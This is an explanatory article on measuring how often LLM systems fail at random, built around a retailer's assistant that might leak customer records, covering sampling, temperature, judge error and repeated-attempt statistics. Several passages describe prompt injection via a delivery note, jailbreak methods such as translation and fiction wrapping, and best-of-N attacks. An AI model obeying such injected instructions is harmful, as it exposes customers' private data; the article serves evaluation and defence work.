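# Certifying and repairing AI systems that fail rarely and at random

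## How a sampled failure differs from a software bug

A language model writes text in small pieces. The software usually picks each piece at random, according to probabilities that the model computes, a process called sampling. As a result, a model can answer a question well a thousand times and then give a harmful answer to the same question. Businesses now use these models as customer-service agents, coding assistants and research tools, so somebody has to judge whether a system fails rarely enough to use and whether a change has fixed a known failure. For ordinary software, engineers do both jobs largely by finding and correcting mistakes in code. A sampled failure may not come from any such mistake, so these methods only partly apply.

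Suppose a retailer's customer-service assistant runs on a language model and handles 40,000 conversations a day. It can look up orders and accounts, but it must never reveal one customer's record to another.

### From scores to a reply

The pieces of text are called tokens, and they can be words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Every model has a fixed vocabulary of them, usually tens or hundreds of thousands. The model takes in all the text so far (the retailer's instructions, the conversation, any records that a search has fetched) and computes one score for each token in the vocabulary. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each score, then dividing each result by the total. The software draws one token according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the process repeats with the longer text.

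Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, describe a toy support agent with only four possible next tokens, each representing an action. The scores are 2.5 for looking up the order, 1.35 for escalating the case, 1.0 for asking a question and −1.0 for denying the request. Softmax turns these into probabilities of 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019. A random-number generator then produces a number between 0 and 1. A number below 0.637 selects the lookup, one from there to 0.839 the escalation, one from there to 0.981 the question, and anything higher the denial. The agent therefore denies the request in about one draw in fifty, although nothing in the system has malfunctioned.

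The probability of a whole output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed in the light of the tokens before it. Suppose a customer asks the retailer's assistant where her parcel is going, and the search has returned two records, hers and a namesake's. Here are three ways the reply might begin, with invented probabilities:

| Reply begins | First token | Second token | Third token | Product |
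|---|---|---|---|---|
| "To 9 Oak" (her address) | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.873 |
| "To 14 Elm" (the namesake's) | 0.90 | 0.002 | 0.95 | 0.00171 |
| "Elm Street 14" (the namesake's) | 0.0005 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.0002 |

If only the last two replies leak the address, the chance of a leak is the sum of their probabilities, 0.00191, or about one in 520. This is the per-attempt failure probability, p, which is the chance that one attempt under stated conditions ends in a given failure.

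Nearly all the improbability of "To 14 Elm" comes from the draw of "14", because "Elm" is almost certain to follow it. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, found a real case of this while testing models with requests for the ingredients of an explosive. One token had a low probability but was repeatedly among the ten most likely, and whenever the software selected it, the model gave a harmful answer.

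The failure probability p has a definite value, but except in special cases nobody can calculate it exactly. In principle, anyone with the model could list every possible output, mark the failing ones and add up their probabilities, but the list is too long. With a vocabulary of 50,000, Hydari and Iqbal count about 9.5 × 10⁹³ possible sequences of just twenty tokens.

### Cutting off the unlikely tokens

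Softmax gives every token in the vocabulary some probability, however low its score, because no power of e is zero. Every reply that can be written with those tokens therefore has some probability too, including leaks, unless the computer rounds a tiny value to zero. This is a property of the formula more than of language models themselves. *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (2026) describes an alternative, sparsemax, which assigns a probability of exactly zero to low-scoring tokens.

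Operators can also set probabilities to zero themselves. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022) describes the general method, which is to keep a set of allowed tokens at each step, set the probability of all others to zero, and rescale the remaining probabilities so that they sum to one. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens. Top-p sampling adds tokens from most to least likely until their probabilities reach a chosen total. In the support example, top-k with k = 2 leaves only the lookup, now at 0.759, and the escalation, at 0.241. Top-p with a total of 0.9 keeps three actions and drops the denial.

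These probabilities are exactly zero, and sometimes the zeros fall on tokens the operator wants to exclude. In the parcel example, top-p at 0.95 would remove "14" as a second token after "To", because "9" alone has a probability of 0.99. But the cut-off ranks tokens by likelihood, not by harm. As *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2023) points out, if a model gives a bad token a higher probability than a good one, no threshold can discard the bad one and keep the good one. The dangerous token that Nazeri and colleagues found would have survived a top-k cut-off of ten.

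The allowed set also changes with every token and every prompt. If another customer words the question differently, or the search lists the namesake first, "14" could have a probability of 0.1 and stay in the set. Rescaling would then make it slightly more likely than before, just as it raised the escalation from 0.202 to 0.241. So a cut-off can rule out a particular leak in a particular context, but not leaks in general.

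### Why temperature zero does not settle it

Temperature is a setting, T, by which the software divides every score before applying softmax. Low values concentrate probability on the leading token and high values spread it out. Hydari and Iqbal's four scores give:

| Next action | T = 0.5 | T = 1.0 | T = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 0.869 | 0.637 | 0.453 |
| Escalate the case | 0.087 | 0.202 | 0.255 |
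| Ask a question | 0.043 | 0.142 | 0.214 |
| Deny the request | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.079 |

Temperature can have a large effect on failures. Nazeri and colleagues sampled one model on one prompt and saw no harmful outputs at a temperature of 0.7 and four at 1.0. At a temperature of zero, the software always takes the top-scoring token instead of drawing one at random. If random draws cause the failures, turning them off seems like the obvious fix.

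Developers cannot change the sampling temperature of several current models. According to AWS's *Claude Fable 5* page, they must set it to 1.0 or leave it unset. For the newer Fable 5.2, they must omit temperature, top-p and top-k, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*. The Chinese company Moonshot AI fixes both temperature and top-p for its kimi-k2.6 model.

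Even if the temperature-zero setting is available and works perfectly, each exact prompt then has one output, so p for that prompt is either 0 or 1. The failures are now a fixed set of prompts, but nobody has a list of them. Customers still write 40,000 different conversations a day, and some will fall in that set. *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* (Schneier and Sanders, 2025) reports that small changes to a query can produce wildly different responses, an effect that opinion pollsters also see in people. Running one prompt a thousand times at temperature zero therefore tests only that prompt. And when a failing token is only slightly more likely than the alternative, removing the randomness turns a failure that occurred about half the time into one that occurs every time.

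Even with the temperature set to zero, a language model can give different answers to the same prompt. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) describes giving Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" a thousand times at temperature zero and getting 80 different answers. All thousand responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's place of birth, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

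The cause is rounding. Computers round after each addition, so the order of a sum can change its result. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server processes many customers' requests together in a batch, and its software chooses the order of additions partly based on the batch's size, which varies with traffic. The last digits of a request's scores therefore depend on how busy the server is. This usually doesn't affect the output, but when two tokens nearly tie for the highest score, it can swap them, and the model then continues a different text.

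Swaps are rare at any given token, but many answers contain at least one. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, compared small models' answers to school mathematics problems when the server ran each request alone and when it ran the same request in a batch of 32. The two answers differed somewhere in 53.8% of cases. Extra training to widen the gap between the top two tokens reduced this to 38.1% but lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 2.9 points. The effect of batching also depended on text length. For one model, with 384-token texts in batches of 8 or 16, batching changed the gap between the leading scores at more than half of all steps. At 512 tokens it changed the gap at none, so someone who tested only at that length would have wrongly concluded that the system was deterministic.

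Thinking Machines Lab solved this problem by rewriting the arithmetic routines so that batch size no longer affects the order of additions. All thousand Feynman answers then came out identical, but a test job that had taken 26 seconds took 42. SGLang, a widely available serving program, now offers the same option with an average slowdown of 34.35%, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). Commercial services tend to promise less. Developers can fix the seed, the starting value of the random-number generator, but Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* page warns that "Deterministic output isn't guaranteed". The drift may also matter at higher temperatures because, as *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) notes, it changes the token probabilities themselves.

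Reproducibility is useful because it lets an engineer replay a leak from the logs and see where the reply went wrong, but it does not affect whether the reply was right.

### A fault with a location

Now suppose the retailer leaked addresses through its ordinary website, before it had any AI. An engineer finds that a line of code made the order page search by surname instead of account number. After the engineer corrects the line, the page returns the right record for every customer, including those whose names no tester tried.

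SQL injection is a well-known fault of this kind. SQL is the language programs use to query databases, and in an SQL injection attack somebody types database commands into a form field, such as the box for a surname, and the database runs them. Parameterised queries prevent this by keeping the typed text separate from the command, so the database can never interpret the text as an instruction, whatever it contains. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), by David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares this with prompt injection, in which an AI system follows instructions hidden in material it reads. For example, an attacker might end a delivery note with a request to list other customers' addresses.

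David C argues that the similarity between the two attacks is dangerous because it leads developers to expect a similar fix. A database engine treats commands and data differently by design, so a programmer can enforce the boundary. A language model receives the retailer's instructions and the delivery note as one run of tokens and computes scores for the next token. Developers can train a model to favour the real instructions, mark the untrusted text or filter suspicious phrases. David C thinks these measures make an attack less likely to succeed, but that there is "a good chance" that no fix will ever work as well against prompt injection as parameterised queries did against SQL injection. This is an expert's judgement, offered without proof. He advises developers to use ordinary code to limit what the system can do when an attack succeeds, a kind of design that has its own guarantees.

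Prompt injection would exist even at temperature zero, because it does not come from random sampling. Like the parcel leak, though, it has no line of code to correct. The same weights (the numbers that training sets inside the model) produce both the right address and the wrong one. Further training can lower the score of "14" after this prompt, but the developer then has to find out how it changed the model's responses to all other prompts.

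### "Free of this fault" and "fails at most this often"

Ordinary software can also fail unpredictably. The Space Shuttle's first software release had a bug with a more than one-in-a-hundred chance of disrupting the computers' synchronisation at start-up. Bertolino and Strigini (1998) cite this bug in *Assessing the risk due to software faults*, where they distinguish two claims that assessors of critical software often conflate.

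They define a program as correct if it behaves properly on every possible demand, and as faulty otherwise. A failure is an event, one occasion on which a faulty program goes wrong. An assessor can then claim that the program is probably free of faults, and put a number on "probably". Or the assessor can claim that it fails at most so often per use. The two numbers enter the chance of a clean record in different ways:

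P(no failure in T uses) = P(fault-free) + P(faulty) × P(no failure in T uses, if faulty)

The first term does not contain T, so an assessor who is justifiably 99% sure that a program is fault-free can promise at most a 1% chance of any failure, over any number of uses. The second term shrinks as the number of uses grows. Bertolino and Strigini consider a flight-critical system with a failure probability of one in ten million per flight. Over 3.6 million flights, made by 400 aircraft in thirty years, the chance of no failures is only about 70%. The retailer's assistant handles as many conversations in ninety days.

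A claim that a system has no faults is very valuable when someone can support it. Bertolino and Strigini think it plausible for very simple programs that engineers have checked exhaustively, such as a few lines comparing a sensor reading with a threshold, and for narrow classes of failure that a formal proof excludes. In other cases, they consider even moderate confidence hard to justify. The claim is even harder to defend for a language model under plain softmax sampling than for a complicated program, because we know from the start that it is false: the failing replies have nonzero probability. Sampling cut-offs change this only for particular contexts. For the model as a whole, the assessor is left with a claim about the failure rate p, and has to say how small it is, for which prompts and on what evidence.

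### Random algorithms that come with a proof

Computer scientists routinely certify random programs, so randomness alone doesn't explain these problems. The Miller–Rabin test, which Michael Rabin published in 1980 based on earlier work by Gary Miller, checks whether a large number is prime, which cryptographic software often needs to do. Given an odd number n, the program writes n − 1 as 2ˢ × d with d odd and picks a random base a between 1 and n − 1. It computes the remainder of aᵈ on division by n, then repeatedly squares the result, up to s − 1 times, keeping only the remainder each time. If n is prime, the sequence of remainders must either start with 1 or contain n − 1. If it does neither, n is certainly composite.

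Some composite numbers pass the test for some bases. For example, 15 passes for bases 1 and 14 and fails for the other twelve. Mathematicians have proved that any odd composite number passes for at most a quarter of the bases. A program that tries twenty independent random bases therefore passes such a number with probability at most (1/4)²⁰, less than one in a trillion. This holds even if someone chose the number to fool the test, because the bound covers every odd composite number and the program draws its own bases at random.

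Nobody has proved a bound of this kind that holds for every prompt to a language model. Without one, repeating a question is not guaranteed to make errors rarer. Schneier and Sanders suggest asking a model the same question several times, in slightly different ways, and combining the answers, which can help on prompts where the model is usually right. On a prompt where it is wrong nine times in ten, the majority will be wrong too, and no proof rules out such prompts. The retailer's assistant sends each reply straight to a customer without taking a majority, so every further attempt is another chance of a leak.

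## Defining the failure, the trial and the conditions

"Never reveal one customer's record to another" works as an instruction to staff, but a tester cannot count failures with it. Suppose the assistant tells a customer that another woman with her name lives in Leeds, or confirms that her ex-husband has an account. Two testers who disagree about these cases will report different failure rates from the same conversations. Before the retailer can estimate p, it needs a definition that settles them, along with several other choices. Here is one:

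| What to fix | The retailer's choice |
|---|---|
| Failure event | The assistant conveys to a customer any item from another customer's record (name, address, contact, order or payment details, or the fact that the person has an account), in a reply, a file or a message, without that person's permission |
| Judge | A program that searches every conversation for other customers' details, and a trained reviewer who confirms or rejects each match |
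| Trial unit | One whole conversation |
| Source of prompts | A random sample of real customers' conversations, with a separate test and a separate figure for attackers |
| Number of attempts | One conversation for a customer, up to 100 for an attacker |
| Operating conditions | One named model version, with the settings, instructions, search tool and output filter in use on the test date |

Under this definition, the assistant does not fail if it opens the wrong record but gives the right address. Counting wrong lookups would give earlier warning, since they probably happen more often than leaks, but most of the failures counted would then have hurt nobody. An invented address that belongs to no customer doesn't count either, though it is a mistake and needs its own failure rate.

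A definition can be precise and still be bad. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the example of defining an undesirable response as one that contains the word "hibiscus". They also found less obvious cases in published jailbreak research. One set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts included a request for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that complying with only one of the set's ten prompts about political activities would clearly break OpenAI's policy, while seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. A model that gave helpful answers to all ten would have scored as completely unsafe in that category.

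### Choosing a judge

Chouldechova and colleagues separate the definition of a failure from the judge, which only approximates that definition. The retailer's program can search all 40,000 conversations a day and always gives the same result for the same text, but it would miss "the house opposite the church on Elm Street". A human reviewer would catch that phrase but cannot read so many conversations. Researchers now often use language models as judges because they can read every conversation and recognise paraphrases, though their mistakes are harder to predict than those of a simple search.

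In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of judge matters. They tried eight kinds of jailbreak on three small open models, using the same 50 harmful requests, and scored the results in three ways. A keyword rule counted an attack as successful if the answer contained no phrase from a list of refusals. A classifier trained on people's preferences between answers gave each answer a risk score. The language model Qwen3-30B followed written instructions to judge whether each answer was a refusal and how specific and convincing it was.

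One of the attacks translated each request into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, then translated the answers back. Its success rate was 96.0% under the keyword rule, 62.7% under the classifier and 2.7% under Qwen3. It ranked first of the eight attacks under the first two judges and last under the third. The researchers read the 50 final answers from one model and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. The keyword rule wrongly counted these answers as successes because they contained no refusal, although they gave no help.

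Qwen3 isn't always the strictest judge. Another attack, which wraps the request in a science-fiction story, had a success rate of 37.3% under Qwen3 and zero under the classifier. Nguyen and colleagues point out that disagreement alone doesn't show which judge is wrong. To find out which is, somebody has to label a sample of the same outputs by hand.

### How judge errors add up

A judge can make two kinds of error. Its sensitivity is the share of real failures that it flags, and its false-positive rate, f, is the share of harmless outputs that it flags by mistake. If the true failure rate is p, then on average:

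share flagged = sensitivity × p + f × (1 − p)

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show how a judge can make two equally safe systems look different. Both systems fail half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of each system's outputs. On the first system, the judge flags 76% of failures and 16% of harmless outputs, so it reports a failure rate of 46%. On the second, it flags 90% of failures and 30% of harmless outputs, so it reports 60%. A tester who knew only the judge's overall accuracy would have no reason to doubt the comparison.

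When failures are rare, the second term of the formula is much larger than the first. Suppose the assistant leaks in one conversation in 10,000, and the retailer's program catches 90% of leaks but also flags 1% of harmless conversations, perhaps because a customer mentioned a neighbour's address herself. In a day's 40,000 conversations, there would be four leaks on average, and the program would catch 3.6 of them and raise about 400 false alarms. It would flag just over 1% of conversations, a hundred times the true rate. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) explains that when failures are common, the share flagged is lower than the true rate, because missed failures outnumber false alarms. For this program, missed leaks and false alarms would cancel out at a true rate of about 9%.

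If the tester knows both error rates, the formula can be solved for p:

p = (share flagged − f) / (sensitivity − f)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends an equivalent correction, with the error rates estimated from outputs that people have labelled. This works well when failures are common, but for the retailer's leaks it needs a far more exact estimate of f than anyone is likely to have. If the tester estimates f at exactly 1%, the correction recovers the true rate of one in 10,000. An estimate of 0.9% gives about twelve in 10,000, and an estimate of 1.1% gives a negative rate.

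Testers also need to check the denominator of a published error rate. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) compares an automated judge with two safety experts on 270 responses and reports a false-positive rate of 3.7% and a false-negative rate of 9.6%. These rates are 10 and 26 responses divided by all 270. But f is a share of the harmless responses only. The judge's other published figures imply that there were about 75 of those, so f is about 13%.

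When failures are rare, having a person check everything the judge flags is more practical. One or two reviewers can read 400 conversations a day. Their checks remove nearly all the false alarms, so the count is too low only by the number of leaks the judge missed. The retailer can estimate the judge's sensitivity by planting invented leaks in old transcripts and counting how many it flags, since a random sample of unflagged conversations would hardly ever contain a missed leak.

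False alarms also accumulate when a tester makes several attempts and counts the request as a failure if the judge flags any of them. If the judge wrongly flags each harmless output with probability f, independently of the others, the chance of at least one false alarm in k harmless outputs is 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ. Nguyen and colleagues calculate this as 39.5% for f = 1% and 50 attempts. With 100 attempts it is 63.4%, even if the model never fails. Real errors are not independent, since a judge that wrongly flags one style of answer will do so repeatedly on prompts that produce it. The false alarms are then concentrated on fewer prompts, so fewer requests are wrongly counted as failures than the formula predicts.

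Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 each of the 50 harmful requests 100 times, with no jailbreak. With one answer per request, all three judges (the keyword rule, the classifier and Qwen3) had reported a success rate of zero. With 100 answers, the rate was 100% under the keyword rule, 80% under the classifier and 50% under Qwen3. One of the researchers read the answers informally and put the rate at about 42%. Repetition seemed to uncover real failures, but more than half of the keyword rule's successes were probably false, and some of the answers were incoherent.

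*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) describes a larger check of this kind. The researchers attacked four open models and had people read 6,642 outputs that an automated judge had flagged as harmful. The readers found 5,205 of them harmless, so nearly four in five flags were false alarms. One of the attacks makes up to 10,000 attempts per request and keeps the output that a judge rates most harmful. In one comparison, this attack had the highest success rate before the researchers corrected for false alarms and the lowest afterwards.

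Four other judges then assessed the outputs, and their accuracy was often close to chance. Their accuracy may not be as low on outputs in general, because one judge had already flagged every output in this set, rightly or wrongly, and the easy refusals were gone. Using a panel of judges did not solve the problem, because on some kinds of request the judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong. Collecting several flagged outputs for a request before counting it as a failure did help.

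A judge can also miss nearly every defect. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an assistant that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. In 100 test conversations, its automated check flagged none, while human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects, such as mishandled order confirmations. The check used a language model to score each conversation for intent, brand voice and personalisation. In a set of 220 conversations, this model noted a suspected bug in 125. Of these notes, 114 described problems with the cart or the confirmation step, and the model filed 113 of them under "brand voice" because it had no category for them. The scores did not affect the pass-or-fail verdict, which the developers had connected only to crashes and a few fixed rules.

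No formula can correct a count of zero from a judge with this fault. The testers would have found the fault if they had planted leaks and checked whether those leaks appeared in the final count.

### One reply, one conversation or one campaign

The retailer could count replies, prompts, conversations or whole attacks, and each choice gives a different rate. Replies are the easiest to count and the closest to what the software produces. But customers and regulators will care about the rate per conversation, which is higher. If a conversation has six replies, a leak in one reply in 10,000 means a leak in roughly one conversation in 1,700.

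A judge also can't detect some failures from a single reply. Zhang and colleagues describe a customer who mentions a dairy allergy halfway through an order and then asks the assistant to confirm the order anyway. To see the problem, the judge has to compare that message with what is already in the cart. To detect a leak, the judge needs to know who the customer is and which records the search returned, because "Your parcel is going to 14 Elm Street" is a good reply to the person who lives there.

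Counting whole conversations makes testing harder. The retailer can't simply replay old conversations against a new model, because each customer's second message responded to the old model's first reply. The retailer has to judge live conversations or have people or software play the customers.

With attackers, the trial unit should be larger still. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that an expert who makes a hundred attempts, adjusting each based on the last, has run one trial because the attempts depend on each other. A second trial must start again with a different person or random seed and carry nothing over. Reporting the campaign as a hundred clean trials exaggerates the evidence a hundredfold.

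Kaur takes an example from the model card Anthropic released with Claude 2 in 2023, which reports a result that mixes two units, prompts and outputs. Anthropic sampled five outputs for each of 328 harmful prompts and reported that in four cases the model gave a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. The four cases are prompts, so the per-prompt rate is 4 in 328, or 1.2%, and Kaur calculates a 95% confidence interval of 0.33% to 3.09%.

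But a user receives outputs, and there were 1,640 of those. Calculating the per-output rate requires the number of harmful outputs, which Kaur could not find in the card. If one bad output was enough to count against a prompt, between four and twenty outputs were bad, or 0.24% to 1.22% of the total. According to the card, about half of the outputs on one of the four prompts were bad. This narrows the range only slightly, but it shows that bad outputs cluster on particular prompts, so the 1,640 outputs are not independent tests.

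Anthropic's launch announcement for Claude 2 was even vaguer, calling the model "2x better at giving harmless responses" than its predecessor on an internal test. More recent disclosures are better. According to VentureBeat, the May 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8 reports both the share of attack attempts that succeeded against the model as a browser agent and the share of test scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded.

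### Whose prompts

Every failure rate is an average over some set of prompts. The retailer's ordinary customers mostly ask where their parcels are. Careless customers mistype their names, paste in a relative's order number or stay logged in on a shared computer. Attackers try to extract records. A random sample of real traffic contains the first two groups in their natural proportions, so it gives the rate that customers experience. It may contain no attackers, and even if it contains some, the retailer can learn little from their share about next month, when one person with a working trick could send thousands of messages.

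Developers often test on benchmarks instead, which are fixed, public sets of prompts. Benchmarks let developers compare models, and they concentrate on difficult requests that are rare in real traffic. Kaur compared two widely used sets of harmful requests, AdvBench (520 prompts) and HarmBench (400), with 9,089 real user queries from a public collection of chatbot conversations. She measured similarity both by the words in the prompts and by a neural network's representation of their meaning. The benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 or 0.19 to each other, but only about 0.06 to the real queries.

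This shows that the benchmarks don't represent ordinary use, but their designers never meant them to. They may still resemble real attacks, though Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attack traffic that could settle whether they do.

Passing every test on one set of prompts does not, by itself, limit the failure rate on another. Suppose the assistant leaks only when the search returns two customers with the same name. If the retailer's testers created a thousand fictional customers, all with different names, the assistant could pass every test, however many they ran. If the search returns customers with the same name in 5% of real conversations, up to 5% of all real conversations could end in a leak.

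To apply a test result to real use, the tester needs a claim about how the two sets of prompts are related, which Kaur calls a linking assumption. One such assumption is that no prompt is more than c times as likely in real use as in the test. The failure rate in use is then at most c times the failure rate in the test, because each failing prompt contributes at most c times as much to the total. If the retailer knows that the test rate is below one in 10,000 and can justify c = 5, it can conclude that the rate in use is below one in 2,000. No such c exists for the test without namesakes, because prompts involving namesakes had no chance of appearing in it.

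An attacker breaks this assumption on purpose, by looking for the prompts that fail and sending only those. In June 2026 the programmer Simon Willison discussed an assistant that had kept a secret through 6,000 attempts by members of the public to extract it (Simon Willison's Weblog, 2026). He welcomed the progress but warned that someone with a more sophisticated approach might still succeed. The 6,000 failed attempts are good evidence of how well the assistant resists those people and the methods they tried.

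### Attempts and operating conditions

Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes Anthropic's results on a prompt injection benchmark. Attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 0.2% of cases on the first attempt and in 2.0% within 15 attempts. The second rate is ten times the first, so anyone who leaves out the number of attempts can report either one and still be correct.

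Researchers sometimes compare results without noticing that they come from different numbers of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a 2023 comparison in which Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 89% for their own jailbreak and 31% for an established one. The new jailbreak had generated 392 outputs per request, and the established jailbreak only one. Even an attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent attempts. Nguyen and colleagues reversed the ranking of two other attacks by changing how many answers each could produce and how it searched for them. One attack led 64% to 32% under the original rules and trailed 16% to 66% under the new ones.

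Operating conditions can matter just as much. In September 2026, Anthropic released one set of weights as two products. Claude Fable 5.1 is for general use and has extra safeguards against misuse in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Vetted organisations can use Claude Mythos 5.1, which relaxes some of those safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two products therefore specifies which one each test used. It also reports that the safety instructions on claude.ai, Anthropic's chat site, improved the model's handling of harmful requests.

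The success rate of prompt injection attacks can depend heavily on the environment, the number of attempts and the safeguards. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment with no added safeguards. When the same model operated a computer through its graphical interface, 17.8% of attacks succeeded on the first attempt and 78.6% had succeeded by the 200th. Safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%. In tests of browser use, Anthropic measured an attack success rate of 8.0% for Claude Opus 4.5 alone, 7.6% with its older safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones.

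Nobody could say which of these numbers is the model's own failure rate. Kaur argues that a rate always depends on the model, the way testers try to provoke a failure, the scoring rule, the kind of threat and the sampling procedure, so changing any of the last four can change the rate even when the model stays the same. The retailer therefore cannot adopt a rate that the model's developer measured with other instructions, tools and prompts. The retailer's own figure applies only to the system it tested. If it later lets the assistant search by phone number as well as by name, the weights will be identical, but the model will receive different records and p may change.

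## Why repeated attempts reach rare failures

Suppose one prompt makes the retailer's assistant leak an address once in 10,000 replies. Somebody who sends it once will almost certainly not get an address, but their chances are much better if they can send it as often as they like.

One attempt passes without a failure with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the odds of the next, two attempts both pass with probability (1 − p)², and k attempts all pass with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance of at least one failure is the remainder:

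P(failure within k attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Attempts are nearly independent when the same prompt is sent in a new conversation each time, because the software draws new random numbers for each reply. When a request is repeated within one conversation, later attempts depend on earlier ones, because the earlier replies become part of the prompt.

When k × p is far below 1, the chance of at least one failure is almost exactly k × p, so ten attempts are about ten times as risky as one. The chance reaches 50% when (1 − p)ᵏ = ½, which gives k = ln 2 / −ln(1 − p). For small p, −ln(1 − p) is nearly equal to p, so k is about ln 2 / p, or 0.69/p attempts. A 95% chance of failure takes about 3/p attempts.

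| p | Attempts for even odds | Failure within 100 | Within 1,000 | Within 40,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 | 63.4% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 693 | 9.5% | 63.2% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 6,931 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 98.2% |
| 0.001% | 69,315 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 33.0% |
| 0.0001% | 693,147 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 3.9% |

If a failure is made ten times rarer, an attacker needs ten times as many attempts to trigger it. That may be enough to stop someone typing by hand, but a script can send thousands of messages overnight.

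### One persistent person or a large crowd

The table's last column could describe one person who makes 40,000 attempts or the retailer's 40,000 daily conversations. An attacker needs only one success. In ordinary traffic nobody is trying to cause a leak, but each leak harms somebody new, so the expected number of failures, n × p for n conversations, is more useful.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that receives a million queries a day and fails on one in a million, so it produces one harmful output a day on average. A footnote treats this average as the chance of at least one failure in a day, but that chance is only 63%, because some days have more than one failure and others have none.

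The two cases also differ mathematically if some prompts are riskier than others. Suppose that 1% of customers' prompts cause a leak 1% of the time and the rest never do. The average failure probability is then one in 10,000. If 40,000 customers each send one random prompt, the chance of at least one leak is 98.2%, as in the table. But if one person picks a prompt at random and sends it 40,000 times, the chance is only 1%, because 99 prompts in 100 never cause a leak. If she picks a new random prompt each time, the chance is again 98.2%. If she knows which prompts can cause a leak, she has an even chance of getting one within 69 attempts.

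### Ten thousand answers to the same request

Angell and colleagues measured the effect of repetition on 313 harmful requests, such as one for help writing a deceptive email to get people's banking details. They used no jailbreaks. They first took one answer from each of five small open models at a temperature of zero (greedy decoding), then sampled 10,000 answers to each request at a temperature of 1.0. An automated judge scored every answer from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and they counted scores of 0.75 or more as harmful.

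| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For Olmo-3-7B, this is an increase from one request to 56. The ranking of the models also depended on the number of samples. The larger Llama model did better than Qwen at first, but worse after about 1,000 samples per request.

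Part of the jump may come from the higher temperature. But the share of requests with at least one harmful answer kept growing with more samples at the same temperature, and only repetition can explain that growth.

Errors by the judge are a more serious concern. It scored about three million answers per model, and if it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, independently each time, 63% of requests that never produced a harmful answer would be counted as failures. False alarms can have caused at most 17.9% of Olmo's requests to be counted as failures, so unless the judge was much more error-prone on the Llama model's answers, most of that model's 74.0% must be real failures.

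### Why the formula fails on averages

Developers often publish one success rate averaged over many targets, and putting that average into the formula can overestimate how often repeated attempts succeed. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong prompt injections against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time on a single attempt in a test by the security firm Gray Swan. The rate was 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within 100, while the formula with p = 4.7% predicts 38% and 99%.

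The formula is correct for any one target, but the targets are not equally difficult. Suppose that 63 targets in every 100 fail on 7.5% of attempts and the other 37 never fail. On average, 4.7% of attempts then cause a failure. After ten attempts, 34.1% of targets have failed at least once, and after 100 attempts, 63.0% have. These invented groups match the published figures almost exactly.

Applying the formula to the average gives too high a number unless all targets are equally difficult, in which case it is exact. Easy targets fail early and add no further failures, while difficult ones last much longer than the average suggests. Similar attacks could have the same effect. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.5 says that Gray Swan chose its attacks from a competition, keeping those that had worked on several models. If many of them use the same trick, a target that resists one will probably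 resist the others, so a hundred attempts are equivalent to far fewer independent ones.

### The Beta mixture

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, replace such invented groups with a smooth curve. Best-of-N sampling means making N separate attempts and counting a success if any of them works. They assume that p varies between targets according to a Beta distribution, a family of curves on the range from 0 to 1. Two positive numbers, α and β, set the curve's shape, and its height at p is

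pᵅ⁻¹ × (1 − p)ᵝ⁻¹ / B(α, β)

Here B(α, β) is the area under the numerator, and dividing by it gives the curve a total area of 1. The average p is α / (α + β), and a small α means many targets have a p close to zero.

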